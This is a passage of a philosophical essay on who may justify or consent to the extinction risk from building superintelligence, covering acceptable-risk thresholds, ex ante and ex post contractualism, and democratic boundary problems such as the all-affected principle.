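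If we also count the people who could still live on Earth in the future, those 8,000 expected deaths become ten billion. If humanity might also settle other galaxies, some of Bostrom's older estimates imply trillions of expected deaths from a risk of 10<sup>-30</sup>. Häggström thinks that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took such calculations literally could never go out. He takes the 8,000 deaths seriously, but he won't call a risk forbidden based on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Shulman and Thornley make the more practical objection that an argument relying on future people would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so democratic governments can't use it to guide policy.

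Some people just choose a limit on the risk they would accept. The Faust parameter had a narrower meaning when Aaronson introduced it in *Should GPT exist?* in 2023. It was the chance of existential catastrophe that he might accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions, and he set it at 2%. Some readers mistook this for an estimate of the danger. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

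The risk a person would accept can be very different from the risk they believe exists. Häggström won't state his own Faust parameter, the risk he would accept, but he thinks the present risk is a double-digit percentage and far above that parameter. Applying one person's parameter to everybody is also odd, because Faust staked only his own soul in the legend.

Even someone who accepts a 2% risk has to decide what the 2% covers. If it applies separately to each new model from each company, the risks accumulate. Suppose every release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction. Humanity's chance of survival falls below half after 35 releases (0.98^35 ≈ 49.3%). Several companies releasing a few models a year each could reach that number within a few years.

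The risks would not be independent. If the first ten models were safe because aligning AI is easier than people feared, the eleventh would probably be safe too, and the total risk would be lower. But later models will also be more capable, and a method that controls a weak system may fail on a stronger one. Either way, a sensible limit has to apply to the whole series of releases. Keeping the total risk below 2% over 35 equally risky releases would allow each one a risk of only about one in 1,700. The companies would also have to share that allowance, and none has the authority to decide how much of it the others may use.

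### Who may act on the answer?

Government agencies use the value of a statistical life every day, but it doesn't give them the right to regulate. A road agency may install crash barriers because a legislature gave it that job, and cost-benefit analysis helps it do the job well. A private citizen with better figures would still have no authority to close a motorway.

Bostrom's surgery comparison leads to the same conclusion. He says whether the patient should have the operation depends on her tolerance for risk, how much she cares about later years, and how much better her life would be afterwards. These are facts about the patient, which is one reason the surgeon has to ask her. With superintelligence, someone must choose a single set of values for everybody. If AI brought infinite wealth but did not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk in Jones's model could be 2.6% or 93%, depending only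 on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Whoever chooses the values can therefore largely decide whether to go ahead.

Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars, and what right anyone has to take AI away from people who want it. Nobody voted on the car before it appeared, and the world would probably be poorer if inventors had needed permission. But governments could watch what cars did and then introduce driving tests, speed limits and seat belts. They couldn't correct a mistake after extinction, so permission matters far more for AI, even though most inventors can do without it.

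A committed utilitarian could say that the right to decide belongs to whoever would get the best results. That argument gives the companies little support. A developer could gain profit and fame and could lose its own staff's lives, but it doesn't bear the risk to the other eight billion people. Economists normally expect a firm in that position to take too much risk. Jones adds that each laboratory can reason that the danger will remain if it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so they all keep racing even if they would be better off stopping together. Someone who cared only about expected results would therefore want a decision-maker who counts everyone's losses and can restrain all the companies.

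Large benefits can still excuse acting without consent in an emergency. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin because he can't reach the owner, but if the owner is home, the hiker should ask first. Asking the public about superintelligence would take time, and some people would die while they waited. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and a year of safety research would reduce it to 9%. At present death rates, about eight people in every thousand would die during a year spent asking, but the lower risk would save ten in every thousand on average, so the delay would save lives overall. If safety research made no progress, up to 60 million people could die because of the delay, and the case for not asking would be much stronger.

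## Can the risk be justified to each person?

The cost-benefit approach adds up gains and losses across people, so enough small gains can outweigh a person's death. Contractualism forbids this kind of adding up, because it holds that an act is right only if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher who developed the view, imagines that an accident in a television transmitter room has left a worker called Jones in agony from electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. With enough viewers, their total annoyance would exceed his pain, and a cost-benefit analyst would have to leave him there.

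*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) sets out the two rules that lead contractualists to free Jones. The first is that people can object to a principle only on the basis of how it affects them personally. The second is that nobody can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Jones can object to agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football, and that objection doesn't get stronger because a million other people would miss them too.

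On this view, a frontier developer would have to justify the risk from superintelligence to a farmer in Malawi by how it affects her own prospects, not by how much the rest of the world might gain. Unlike the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, she objects from her actual position. If the developer were certain to kill her, her complaint would be as strong as Jones's. But the developer exposes her only to a chance of death, and contractualists disagree about how much such a chance counts.

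### Three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Doctors can produce only one of these:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the other children.
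- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but can't work for the other 1,000 because of their genes, and the doctors know who they are.

Contractualists agree that Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3, which would kill 1,000 children whose identities are known in advance. Each of them can object that she will die so that other children can keep the use of a leg. Vaccine 2 would also kill about 1,000 children, but nobody knows which ones, and contractualists disagree about whether Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 2.

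Ex ante contractualists judge a principle by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) supposes that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. On these numbers, each child's expected value is 9.99 with Vaccine 2 and 8 with Vaccine 1. A doctor whose only patient was Ann would choose Vaccine 2 for her, and Frick argues that the same reasoning holds for each of the other 999,999 children. Afterwards the doctor can tell every family, including those whose children died, that he did what was best for their child given what he knew.

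Ex post contractualists judge a principle by what people end up suffering. Some child will almost certainly die from Vaccine 2, and her complaint will be stronger than that of any child with a paralysed leg, so they choose Vaccine 1. Scanlon originally held this view but credits Frick with changing his mind.

Most people would probably choose Vaccine 2. But ex ante reasoning can also justify things that most people would condemn. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses a rule that lets doctors perform painful and dangerous experiments on a few people, picked at random and against their will. Beforehand, everyone could expect to gain from such a rule, since medicine would advance and each person would probably not be picked. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it would justify such a rule.

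Rüger objects to Frick's view with a case in which nobody knows the victims' names. Suppose the doctors have tested all the children and know that Vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure has erased their names. Every child now has a 0.1% chance of dying, as with Vaccine 2, so Frick's view permits a vaccine that it forbade when the doctors still had the list. Rüger can't see why losing the list should make a difference, since the same children would die either way.

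In another of his cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but splinter and disfigure the hostages inside. Disfigurement leaves a person's wellbeing at 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists must save her, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Shooting at the ordinary box is then in every hostage's interest beforehand, so Frick's view lets Zeta die. It is hard to believe that she could lose her right to be rescued just because the boxes are opaque.

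In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021), Steuwer offers a way to keep Vaccine 2 and still save Zeta. He gives a full complaint to anyone whose fate is already fixed, even if nobody can identify them, and a discounted complaint to people whose fate still depends on chance. Suikkanen instead starts from the harms people actually suffer, but also counts the risks they have had to live with. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, which Rüger surveyed again in *Contractualism and Risk* (2025).

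### When everyone shares the same fate

Some harms from AI would resemble the villain's boxes. If criminals used AI to build a weapon, it would kill some people and spare others, and nobody could name the victims in advance. Extinction has no hidden victim like Zeta, because everyone would share the same outcome.

Steuwer shows why this matters with examples in which a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. The government can stop it either in a way that makes one Florida man, Bob Johnson, lose a leg, or in a way that endangers all 40 million Californians. In one version, a roulette wheel picks exactly one Californian to die. In another, each Californian has a gun pointed at them with an independent one in 40 million chance of killing them, so there is a 63% chance that somebody dies. In a third, a gas has a one in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing every Californian.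 In all three versions, each Californian has a one in 40 million chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one.

Ex ante contractualists would accept the risk to California to save Bob's leg in every version of the case. Ex post contractualists can refuse the roulette wheel, because it is certain to kill someone. But the gas will almost certainly kill nobody, and even the worst-off Californian can object only to a one in 40 million chance of death. Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists must therefore permit the gas. They could forbid it by adding up 40 million tiny complaints, but by the same reasoning they would have to leave Jones in the transmitter room.

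A 1% risk of death for each of eight billion people can also take different forms. In the first column below, each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. In the second, there is a single 1% chance that everyone dies.

| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99% |
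| Strongest complaint, ex ante | A 1% risk of death | A 1% risk of death |
| Strongest complaint, ex post | Death | A 1% risk of death |

With independent risks, the number of deaths would almost certainly be within 30,000 of 80 million. Ex ante contractualists treat the independent and shared risks alike, accepting either if each person can expect to gain enough from it. Ex post contractualists forbid the independent risks unless forbidding them would harm someone as much as death would, but they discount the shared risk as ex ante contractualists do. Endörfer says the ex post view automatically rules out a harm that can't be compensated, such as death, only when someone is nearly certain to suffer it. So the supposedly stricter version of contractualism might ban flights over villages, because falling parts will eventually kill someone, but permit a project with a 10% chance of killing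 everyone, because those deaths are far from certain.

The ex post view explains why killing 800 million people at random seems worse than running a 10% risk of extinction, since the killing is certain to have victims. But it is strange that a danger becomes easier to justify because everyone would die together. An ex post contractualist could avoid this by refusing to discount complaints for the improbability of harm, which is how Zameska (2025) describes the view in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Even a one in a billion chance of extinction would then give everyone a full complaint against being killed, but a neighbour's toaster would give the same complaint to anyone it had a tiny chance of killing.

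Ex post contractualists can sometimes accept a practice even if it is certain to kill people. Endörfer gives the example of ambulances, which kill a few people by speeding but would let more patients die if they kept to the speed limit. People on both sides stand to die, and Scanlon allows the number on each side to break such a tie. A developer could argue that superintelligence would likewise save everyone who would otherwise die of disease, but the comparison is weak if safer medical AI could save nearly as many of them.

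The risk from superintelligence falls equally on everyone, but that may not count in a developer's favour. In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for equal risks can conflict with a preference for avoiding catastrophes. Suppose one plan for rescuing two trapped miners would certainly kill the older man and save the younger. A second plan would give each of them a separate 50% chance of dying. The second plan is fairer, but it has a 25% chance of killing both. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths, and who prefers one certain death to an even chance of none or two, has to choose the less equal plan.

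The miners could escape the conflict by drawing straws, so that each had a 50% chance of dying and exactly one died. No such lottery is possible for extinction, because extinction kills everyone. That makes a shared risk of extinction as equal as a risk of death can be, and it is also why the risk is so catastrophic.

### Whose complaint is strongest?

People who face the same chance of dying don't all stand to lose the same amount. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it went well and would kill everyone immediately if it didn't. By the same reasoning as in Bostrom's model, a person with *L* years left gains in expectation if the risk *x* satisfies

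(1 − *x*) × (*L* + 20) > *L*

which means that *x* must be below 20/(*L* + 20). Someone with 60 years left gains only below 25%, but someone with 8 years left gains at any risk below about 71%.

| Years left | Gains if the risk is below | Change in expected years at 10% risk | Change at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | +12 | −4 |
| 40 | 33% | +14 | +2 |
| 20 | 50% | +16 | +8 |
| 8 | 71% | +17.2 | +11.6 |

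At a 10% risk, everyone in the table gains, so an ex ante contractualist would approve of launching superintelligence for the same reason they would approve of Vaccine 2, at least if the only alternative were never to build it. At 30%, people with 60 years left would lose four expected years if it were launched, but people with 8 years left would lose 11.6 if nobody built it. The second group has the stronger complaint, so the first can't veto the launch. The two complaints are equally strong at a risk of about 37%, and an ex ante contractualist would side with the people with 60 years left only if the risk were higher.

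But a complaint's strength may depend on more than expected years. An 80-year-old and a sick child may both have 8 years left, though only the 80-year-old has already had a long life. The person with 60 years left also objects that a company might kill her, while the patient objects that it might not save him. Anyone who thinks killing is harder to justify than failing to save will side with her even if the risk is well below 37%. The size of the benefit also matters, because if success gave everyone 1,400 years, both would gain at any risk up to about 95%, and their ages would hardly matter.

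The table also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose five years of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and people know exactly how long they have left. Waiting gives someone with 60 years left about 76 expected years instead of 72. Someone with four years left would have 21.6 expected years if the launch went ahead now, but would die before a delayed launch, so he would lose 17.6 expected years by waiting. The strongest complaint is therefore against waiting, and this would be true even if he were the only dying person in the world.

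Refusing to add up complaints protects Jones from the football fans, but here it would make billions of people bear twice the risk of death for the sake of one patient, which is hard to accept. Steuwer would let complaints add up when each is serious enough to compete with the complaint on the other side. Losing four years of life is much more serious than missing a football match, so billions of people's lost years could outweigh the patient's loss. This repair is reasonable, but it brings back some of the arithmetic that contractualists wanted to avoid.

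The founders of AI companies may have billions of dollars at stake, but their gains carry little weight under contractualism. The strength of a complaint depends on the burden on the person who makes it, and a founder who had to stop would still be rich. Thousands of shareholders also cannot combine their losses into a stronger complaint. A patient with four years to live has a much better argument for building superintelligence than the founders or shareholders do.

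Large private gains can even make the risk harder to justify. Endörfer notes that people can reject some conduct, whatever its results, because it is unfair or threatens their autonomy. Nobody may shoot at strangers' legs, for instance, even if he fully compensates everyone he hits. People could make a similar complaint about a company that endangers them mainly to enrich its owners. A company that was really trying to save patients would have a better answer, but it would need to show that it had looked for a safer way.

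### Sharing the benefits as a condition

The comparison by age assumes that everyone gets the extra 20 years. If the farmer in Malawi has 40 years left and superintelligence brings her nothing, she loses four expected years at a 10% risk, and no risk is worth taking for her. She is like Jeb, an Amish farmer in an example Endörfer takes from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb lives under a flight path but never flies. Each of the ten million people in his position has a one in a million chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts, and one day debris takes off his arm.

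Endörfer considers three rules: ban flights, allow them without compensation, or allow them with it. On the ex ante view, the people under the flight path can't insist on a ban, because passengers would lose more from it than anyone on the ground would lose from a one in a million risk. But they can reject flights without compensation, since paying them would leave them better off and passengers could still fly. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. A dying patient's complaint may outweigh the farmer's demand that companies stop, but it doesn't outweigh her demand for a share, because he can still have his cure if she gets the same medicine. On this argument, a developer may expose her to the risk only if it gives her that share.

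The timing of the payment matters too. An airline could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents for the risk, or give $500,000 to each person it injures. The expected payment per person is the same, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the second scheme. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, who has just lost an arm, that he has already had his 50 cents. Endörfer thinks this supports the ex post view, on which Jeb can demand the $500,000. The argument also supports a fund for people who lose their jobs to AI or suffer a cyberattack that uses it, but people can be compensated for extinction only in advance.

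A promise to share the benefits is also worth less to the farmer if she might never receive them. By the time she could collect, the company might be more powerful than her government. If she has a 50% chance of getting the 20 years, her expected gain is 10 years, and the highest risk worth taking for someone with 40 years left falls from 33% to 20%. A law that gave her an enforceable claim before the launch would do more to justify the risk than a statement of good intentions.

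Even an enforceable share would not amount to consent. Contractualists consider the reasons that people in a given position normally have, which may differ from the actual person's. If the farmer doesn't want 20 more years, or thinks no benefit could justify gambling with her children's lives, a contractualist may still conclude that someone in her position couldn't reasonably reject the risk. Using these general reasons makes the view workable for eight billion people, but it also means a developer could satisfy it without asking her.

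### Can people who are never born complain?

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would stop millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. Someone who never exists has no life that a principle could make worse, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any individual. On this view, humanity could die out without wronging anyone if every person freely decided not to have children. A superintelligence that killed everyone would still wrong eight billion people. *What we owe to future people* (Finneron-Burns 2024) applies contractualism to duties between generations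 more broadly.

Frick has also argued that the loss of possible future people doesn't make causing extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualists need not exclude merely possible people. One reason to agree is that a principle permitting extinction would determine whether such people get lives worth living, which seems at least as important as anything else a principle could do to them. But if merely possible people count, it is hard to see how to limit their claims. For example, couples who decide against a third child would seem to owe that possible child a justification.

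Zameska's argument supports Finneron-Burns. Suppose someone must either fire a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at a person in front of him, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska thinks he should destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and can demand a justification, while the box may be empty. After extinction, there would certainly be no future generations to demand one.

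Zameska admits that the view seems to recommend destroying the box even if it has a one in six chance of containing 100 people. That would be a terrible choice. Zameska attributes this result to contractualism's general rule against adding up different people's claims, and grants that some people will take the result as a reason to reject contractualism altogether.

A permanent loss of control over AI would be different, because people might go on being born into a world they couldn't govern. They would exist, so they could object. But such an upheaval would also change which people met and had children, so most of those born later would owe their existence to it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can complain about an event if she would never have lived without it.

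Leaving out the never-born removes the largest loss from the case against extinction. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies contractualism to charity and favours the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. A gift of nets can greatly reduce one child's risk of dying, while a gift to AI safety reduces each person's risk by a tiny amount. But a frontier developer, unlike a donor, is choosing whom to endanger. If the researchers' median estimate of 5% is right, each person alive has a substantial complaint, even without counting her descendants.

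## Who would have to be asked?

Even if a company could justify the risk to each person, it would not have asked any of them to accept it. Anyone organising a vote on whether companies may build superintelligence would first have to decide who could vote. The voters might be Americans, since many of the leading companies are American, or the citizens of every country with an AI industry, or every adult alive.

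A vote can't settle who would have to be asked, because someone would first have to decide who may take part in that vote, and so on without end. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people," and the political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983.

*Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) gives the example of Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, while the British government acted for voters in the rest of the United Kingdom. Someone had to choose that arrangement before anyone voted, and a different choice of voters might have produced a different result. Whelan thought that democratic theory had no principled way to choose the voters. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in an essay in Bowman (2022), *Studies on the Democratic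 Boundary Problem*, points out that Whelan admitted this casts doubt on every later vote.

### Everyone a decision might affect

The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should be allowed to vote in US elections because US politics affected it so much.

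Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle reaches even further. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains the argument with a choice that would change one person's life if it went one way and another person's if it went the other. Suppose a council can afford one new bus route, through either the eastern village or the western one. If only the people whose lives the decision actually changes may vote, nobody can know who should have voted until the vote is over, because the eastern villagers are entitled to vote if the bus goes east and the western villagers if it goes west.

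Both villages could vote, since the decision might affect either. But the council could also have spent the money on a clinic or sent it abroad as famine relief, so everyone who might have received it has an interest in the decision too. Goodin accepts the implication that, in principle, almost everyone alive should have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made.

He thinks it does no harm to include people with nothing at stake, because they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote from prejudice, or because they want to control how their neighbours live. Random votes also don't cancel out exactly. Suppose 1,000 people with something at stake split 600 to 400, and a million others vote by coin toss. The random votes would reverse the result about four times in ten.

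Lagerspetz's main objection is that people wanted to use the principle to draw boundaries, and Goodin's version draws none. That is a serious problem for decisions about bus routes but not for catastrophic AI risk, because extinction would kill everyone and there would be no one unaffected to leave out. Refusing to build superintelligence could also affect anyone it might have cured.

Even a much narrower version of the principle would include all of humanity here. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) would include only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. The US Congress could restrict training runs on American soil, and some of the AI companies' own staff have publicly warned of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible could deny that it is foreseeable,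 but that objection is again about the size of the risk.

### A company in California and people in Kenya

Fung and Gray begin with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. The project gives some places a milder climate and others worse storms. Texas doesn't care, the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice, and another country sends soldiers to stop him. Fung and Gray ask whether foreigners should have a say even if the United States were well governed and its people supported the project.

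Now suppose that a company in California is training an AI system that has a small chance of killing everyone, including more than 50 million people in Kenya. The main theories disagree about who should decide:

| Theory | Who decides about the training run | What Kenyans can demand |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle | Everyone in the world | A vote, on Goodin's version |
| All-subjected principle | Those bound by US law | No vote, unless the rules bind them too |
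| Territorial self-government | Americans, through their government | Fair consideration of their interests |
| Influence in proportion to stake | Everyone, with more power for those with more at stake | About as much power as Americans, if the danger is extinction |

Under the all-subjected principle, only people whom the rules bind are entitled to help make them. Olympe de Gouges appealed to this idea during the French Revolution when she declared that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. A vote gives people some protection against domination by a government that can force them to obey. An American law permitting the training run would not order anyone in Kenya to do anything, so the principle would give Kenyans no vote on a project that might kill them. It is hard to see why people should get a vote if a government can execute them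 but not if it can expose them to a fatal accident.

Defenders of the all-subjected principle can answer that a state claims a right to obedience from its own subjects, but not from Kenyans. Goodin points out that states do claim some authority over foreigners, for example by outlawing terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they happen. Miller (2020) replies in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that such laws hardly affect most foreigners' lives, and that the subjection that matters shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others. A permanent loss of control to AI would do that to everyone in Kenya. The principle might therefore give Kenyans a vote on a system that could rule them, but not on one that could only kill them, which is a strange result.

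David Miller prefers this principle to the all-affected one but thinks it is incomplete, because it takes for granted which territory a government covers and which issues it may decide. He favours groups whose members can treat one another as political equals and feel some solidarity. Such a group makes many decisions together, so people who lose one vote can expect to win others. Existing states often fit this description, so on this view Americans would normally decide what happens in California. They would owe Kenyans due consideration and sometimes consultation, but would seldom have to include them in the decision.

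Miller supports this with the case of a job applicant, who has a lot at stake but should not sit on the selection committee because the decision ought to be impartial and the applicant would bias it. But Americans deciding about the training run are not impartial either. They face the same danger as Kenyans and may expect more of the benefits, since the companies pay taxes and wages in the United States and new medicines may reach Americans first. And people who lose a vote on whether to risk extinction may never get another vote. Miller accepts that some issues belong at a different level of government, and that states can make legitimate rules by negotiating, without a worldwide vote. Kenya's government could then speak for Kenyans, as it would in talks on an AI treaty.

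The political philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would instead give people power in proportion to their stakes. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, they argue that equal power can be disrespectful to the people a decision affects most, because it lets others with little at stake overrule them. Suppose a proposal would give 60 people one unit of wellbeing each and take three units from each of 40 others. It passes by 60 to 40 if votes are equal, but fails by 120 to 60 if they are weighted by stake. The second result is better because the total losses are twice the total gains. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes in their own interests, weighted voting always picks the option with the larger total wellbeing, even if that total gives extra weight to the worst-off.

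Brighouse and Fleurbaey think national elections can use equal votes because citizens' stakes are roughly equal. By that reasoning, a Kenyan and an American should have about equal power over a risk of extinction. Brighouse and Fleurbaey believe so many issues now have worldwide consequences that their principle, that power should be proportional to stakes, "cries out" for some kind of world government.

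However, stakes are hard to measure even when everyone could die. In the earlier comparison by age, a launch at a 30% risk reduced life expectancy by four years for a person with 60 years left and raised it by 11.6 years for a person with 8 years left. Measuring stakes by the size of that change would give the older person almost three times as many votes as the younger one, but measuring them by the years each could lose if the launch went wrong would give the younger person more than seven times as many.

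Lagerspetz objects that weighted voting works only if people already agree on what is at stake, for whom, and how to balance those stakes, which is most of what they argue about in politics. Past governments also used the idea to favour the rich. Sweden and Finland once gave each voter in local elections between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Equal votes ignore real differences in stake, but nobody has to measure those differences, and equal votes are fairer when a danger could kill everybody.

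### Voice, vote and veto

The all-affected principle means different things in different formulations. Justinian's maxim requires everyone's approval, which gives each person a veto. Dahl wrote of a right to participate in government, which suggests a vote. Fung and Gray write that affected people should be able to influence a decision, which might mean only a chance to speak.

Much of the principle's appeal depends on which of these meanings people have in mind. Most people would agree that a country planning a nuclear power station beside its border should give the neighbours a say. They probably mean that the country should listen to the neighbours and take their safety seriously. Few would conclude that the neighbours should vote in the country's next election, or that any one of them should be able to forbid the power station.

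Lagerspetz rejects the stronger versions but accepts that people significantly affected by a decision usually have a right to be heard. They may be entitled to information, consultation, an appeal or a lawsuit. Kenyans could have these rights without a world government. The company could publish its risk assessments and hold hearings in Nairobi, and American law could let foreigners challenge a training run in court. Officials could also have a duty to consider the danger to people abroad. Fung and Gray count this kind of consideration as a weaker form of influence.

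If people have only a voice, a company can listen to them and carry on as before. The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein made this complaint in 1969, when she ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder. She put consultation on the lower rungs, calling it tokenism, and real power for citizens at the top. *Position* (2025) uses her ladder and nine case studies to propose a four-tier "Right to AI", which includes collective ownership of data and public oversight of how companies design AI systems. This could work well for a system that allocates school places, because parents can report its mistakes and have them corrected. But people in Kenya would have to object to a superintelligence before they saw how it turned out.

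A vote would give Kenyans some power, but only about one in 200 of the world's adults lives in Kenya. The training run would go ahead even if every Kenyan voted against it, as long as a narrow majority elsewhere voted for it. The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, points out that minorities often lack the votes to defend their interests, and that people in a continental or global electorate may lack the information to vote well. A legal right that no majority can remove may protect minorities better. Still, a worldwide vote would stop Americans from accepting the danger for everyone in return for benefits that go mainly to Americans.

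Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, acknowledges that people dismiss a worldwide vote as wildly unrealistic. He observes that in countries that became democracies, votes for everyone came late, after earlier steps had limited the ruler's arbitrary power and made the ruler accountable to someone. A government could follow the same order with AI companies by first stopping them from deciding alone, then making them answer to a public body, and then widening that body. However, widening the vote within countries took generations, and the companies hope to build superintelligence within years.

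A veto for each person would require everyone's consent, and at least one adult would certainly refuse. A veto for each government is more realistic, since there are only about 200 of them. If companies needed every government's permission for a training run, a single refusal would stop it, but if a ban needed every government's agreement, a single refusal would let the run continue. The present situation is closer to the second case, because any country with a capable AI company can decline to restrain it. In effect, a few governments can block a worldwide halt, but a government without such a company, like Kenya's, can't refuse the risk on behalf of its citizens.

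### People who cannot be asked

More than two billion of the people at risk are children. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, thinks parents can represent them reasonably well, because parents know their children and usually want them to do well. Some people would make this explicit by giving parents extra votes. Goodin would rather give those votes to grandparents, who he suspects are more disinterested.

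Grandparents might be a poor choice to represent children on superintelligence, because people with few years left can gain from a launch at risks that would be far too high for their grandchildren. Many grandparents would put the child first, but a guardian should not have this conflict of interest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents are specially qualified to judge children's long-term political interests either, and would have the whole electorate represent children on the main political issues.

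People who don't exist yet are harder to represent. Goodin explains that personal guardianship stops working over long periods, because nobody can feel a parent's responsibility for descendants in 300 years. If every couple had two children and a generation lasted 30 years, each person would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, and each of those descendants would have 1,024 ancestors in our generation. (Goodin says 256, but the correct figure makes his point stronger.) He suggests a Commissioner for the Future, who could make formal complaints when the state broke its legal duties to future people. A majority could vote to abolish the office, but Goodin thinks it would be undemocratic to leave future people without protection.

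Goodin also argues that no electorate may take away a later electorate's power to govern itself, much as John Stuart Mill thought that respect for free choice doesn't extend to selling oneself into slavery. A permanent loss of control over AI would take that power from every later generation, so on this view even a worldwide majority could not legitimately choose it. It is less clear whether a majority could accept a 1% chance of it, since many ordinary decisions carry a small risk of permanently limiting what later generations can do.

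The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius takes representation further by imagining "guardian angels" who vote in the interests of future people. According to Bowman's preface, he finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total wellbeing, including that of people who might exist later. A likely reason is how many future people there could be. If each of the 10<sup>16</sup> people who could still live on Earth had an angel, the angels would outnumber living voters by more than a million to one, so living people's votes would almost never matter.

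In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö avoids this result by arguing that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. If so, leaving them out doesn't breach the all-affected principle. The idea that a great upheaval changes who is born gives his claim some support. But most people would find it hard to believe that a permanent loss of control to AI would not affect the people who had to live under it.

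Lagerspetz makes a different objection, which applies however good the representatives are. Representation counts as participation only if the people represented can authorise their representatives, and the unborn can't. He thinks appointing someone to speak for them might improve a decision, but they still wouldn't have taken part in it.

The same problem is even clearer for consent. Parents can consent to an operation their child needs, but their authority comes from their duty to look after the child. They can't volunteer the child for a deadly experiment because it might help other people. A Commissioner for the Future could likewise object to a risk on behalf of future people, or argue that taking it would be in their interests, but neither the commissioner nor anyone else could consent for them.

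Some philosophers have asked whether AI systems should have a say too. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, also writing in Bowman's collection, argue that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle rules this out. To qualify, an AI system would have to be able to act as a political agent and have a moral status that made its interests count. They are uncertain whether any AI system will ever meet these conditions.

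### Who defines the danger?

Voters also need someone to describe the danger to them, and a small academic field has supplied much of the vocabulary. Two of its critics, Cremer and Kemp, worked at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that helped to build it. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the field's most influential work relies on an unusual combination of moral views: total utilitarianism, the belief that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, and the belief that concern for the distant future should often determine what we do now.

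Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these views are unusual is suggestive but thin. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In another, 90% of 760 members of an association that promotes human enhancement were men. Neither survey included the general public, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on what people want from the far future.

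Cremer and Kemp's stronger point is about how existential risk is defined. Nick Bostrom's influential definition covers both extinction and a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is possible. Cremer and Kemp point out that if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, this would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Suppose voters were asked how to minimise existential risk. By this definition, never building superintelligence might itself be a catastrophe, although many of them might be happy to live in that world.

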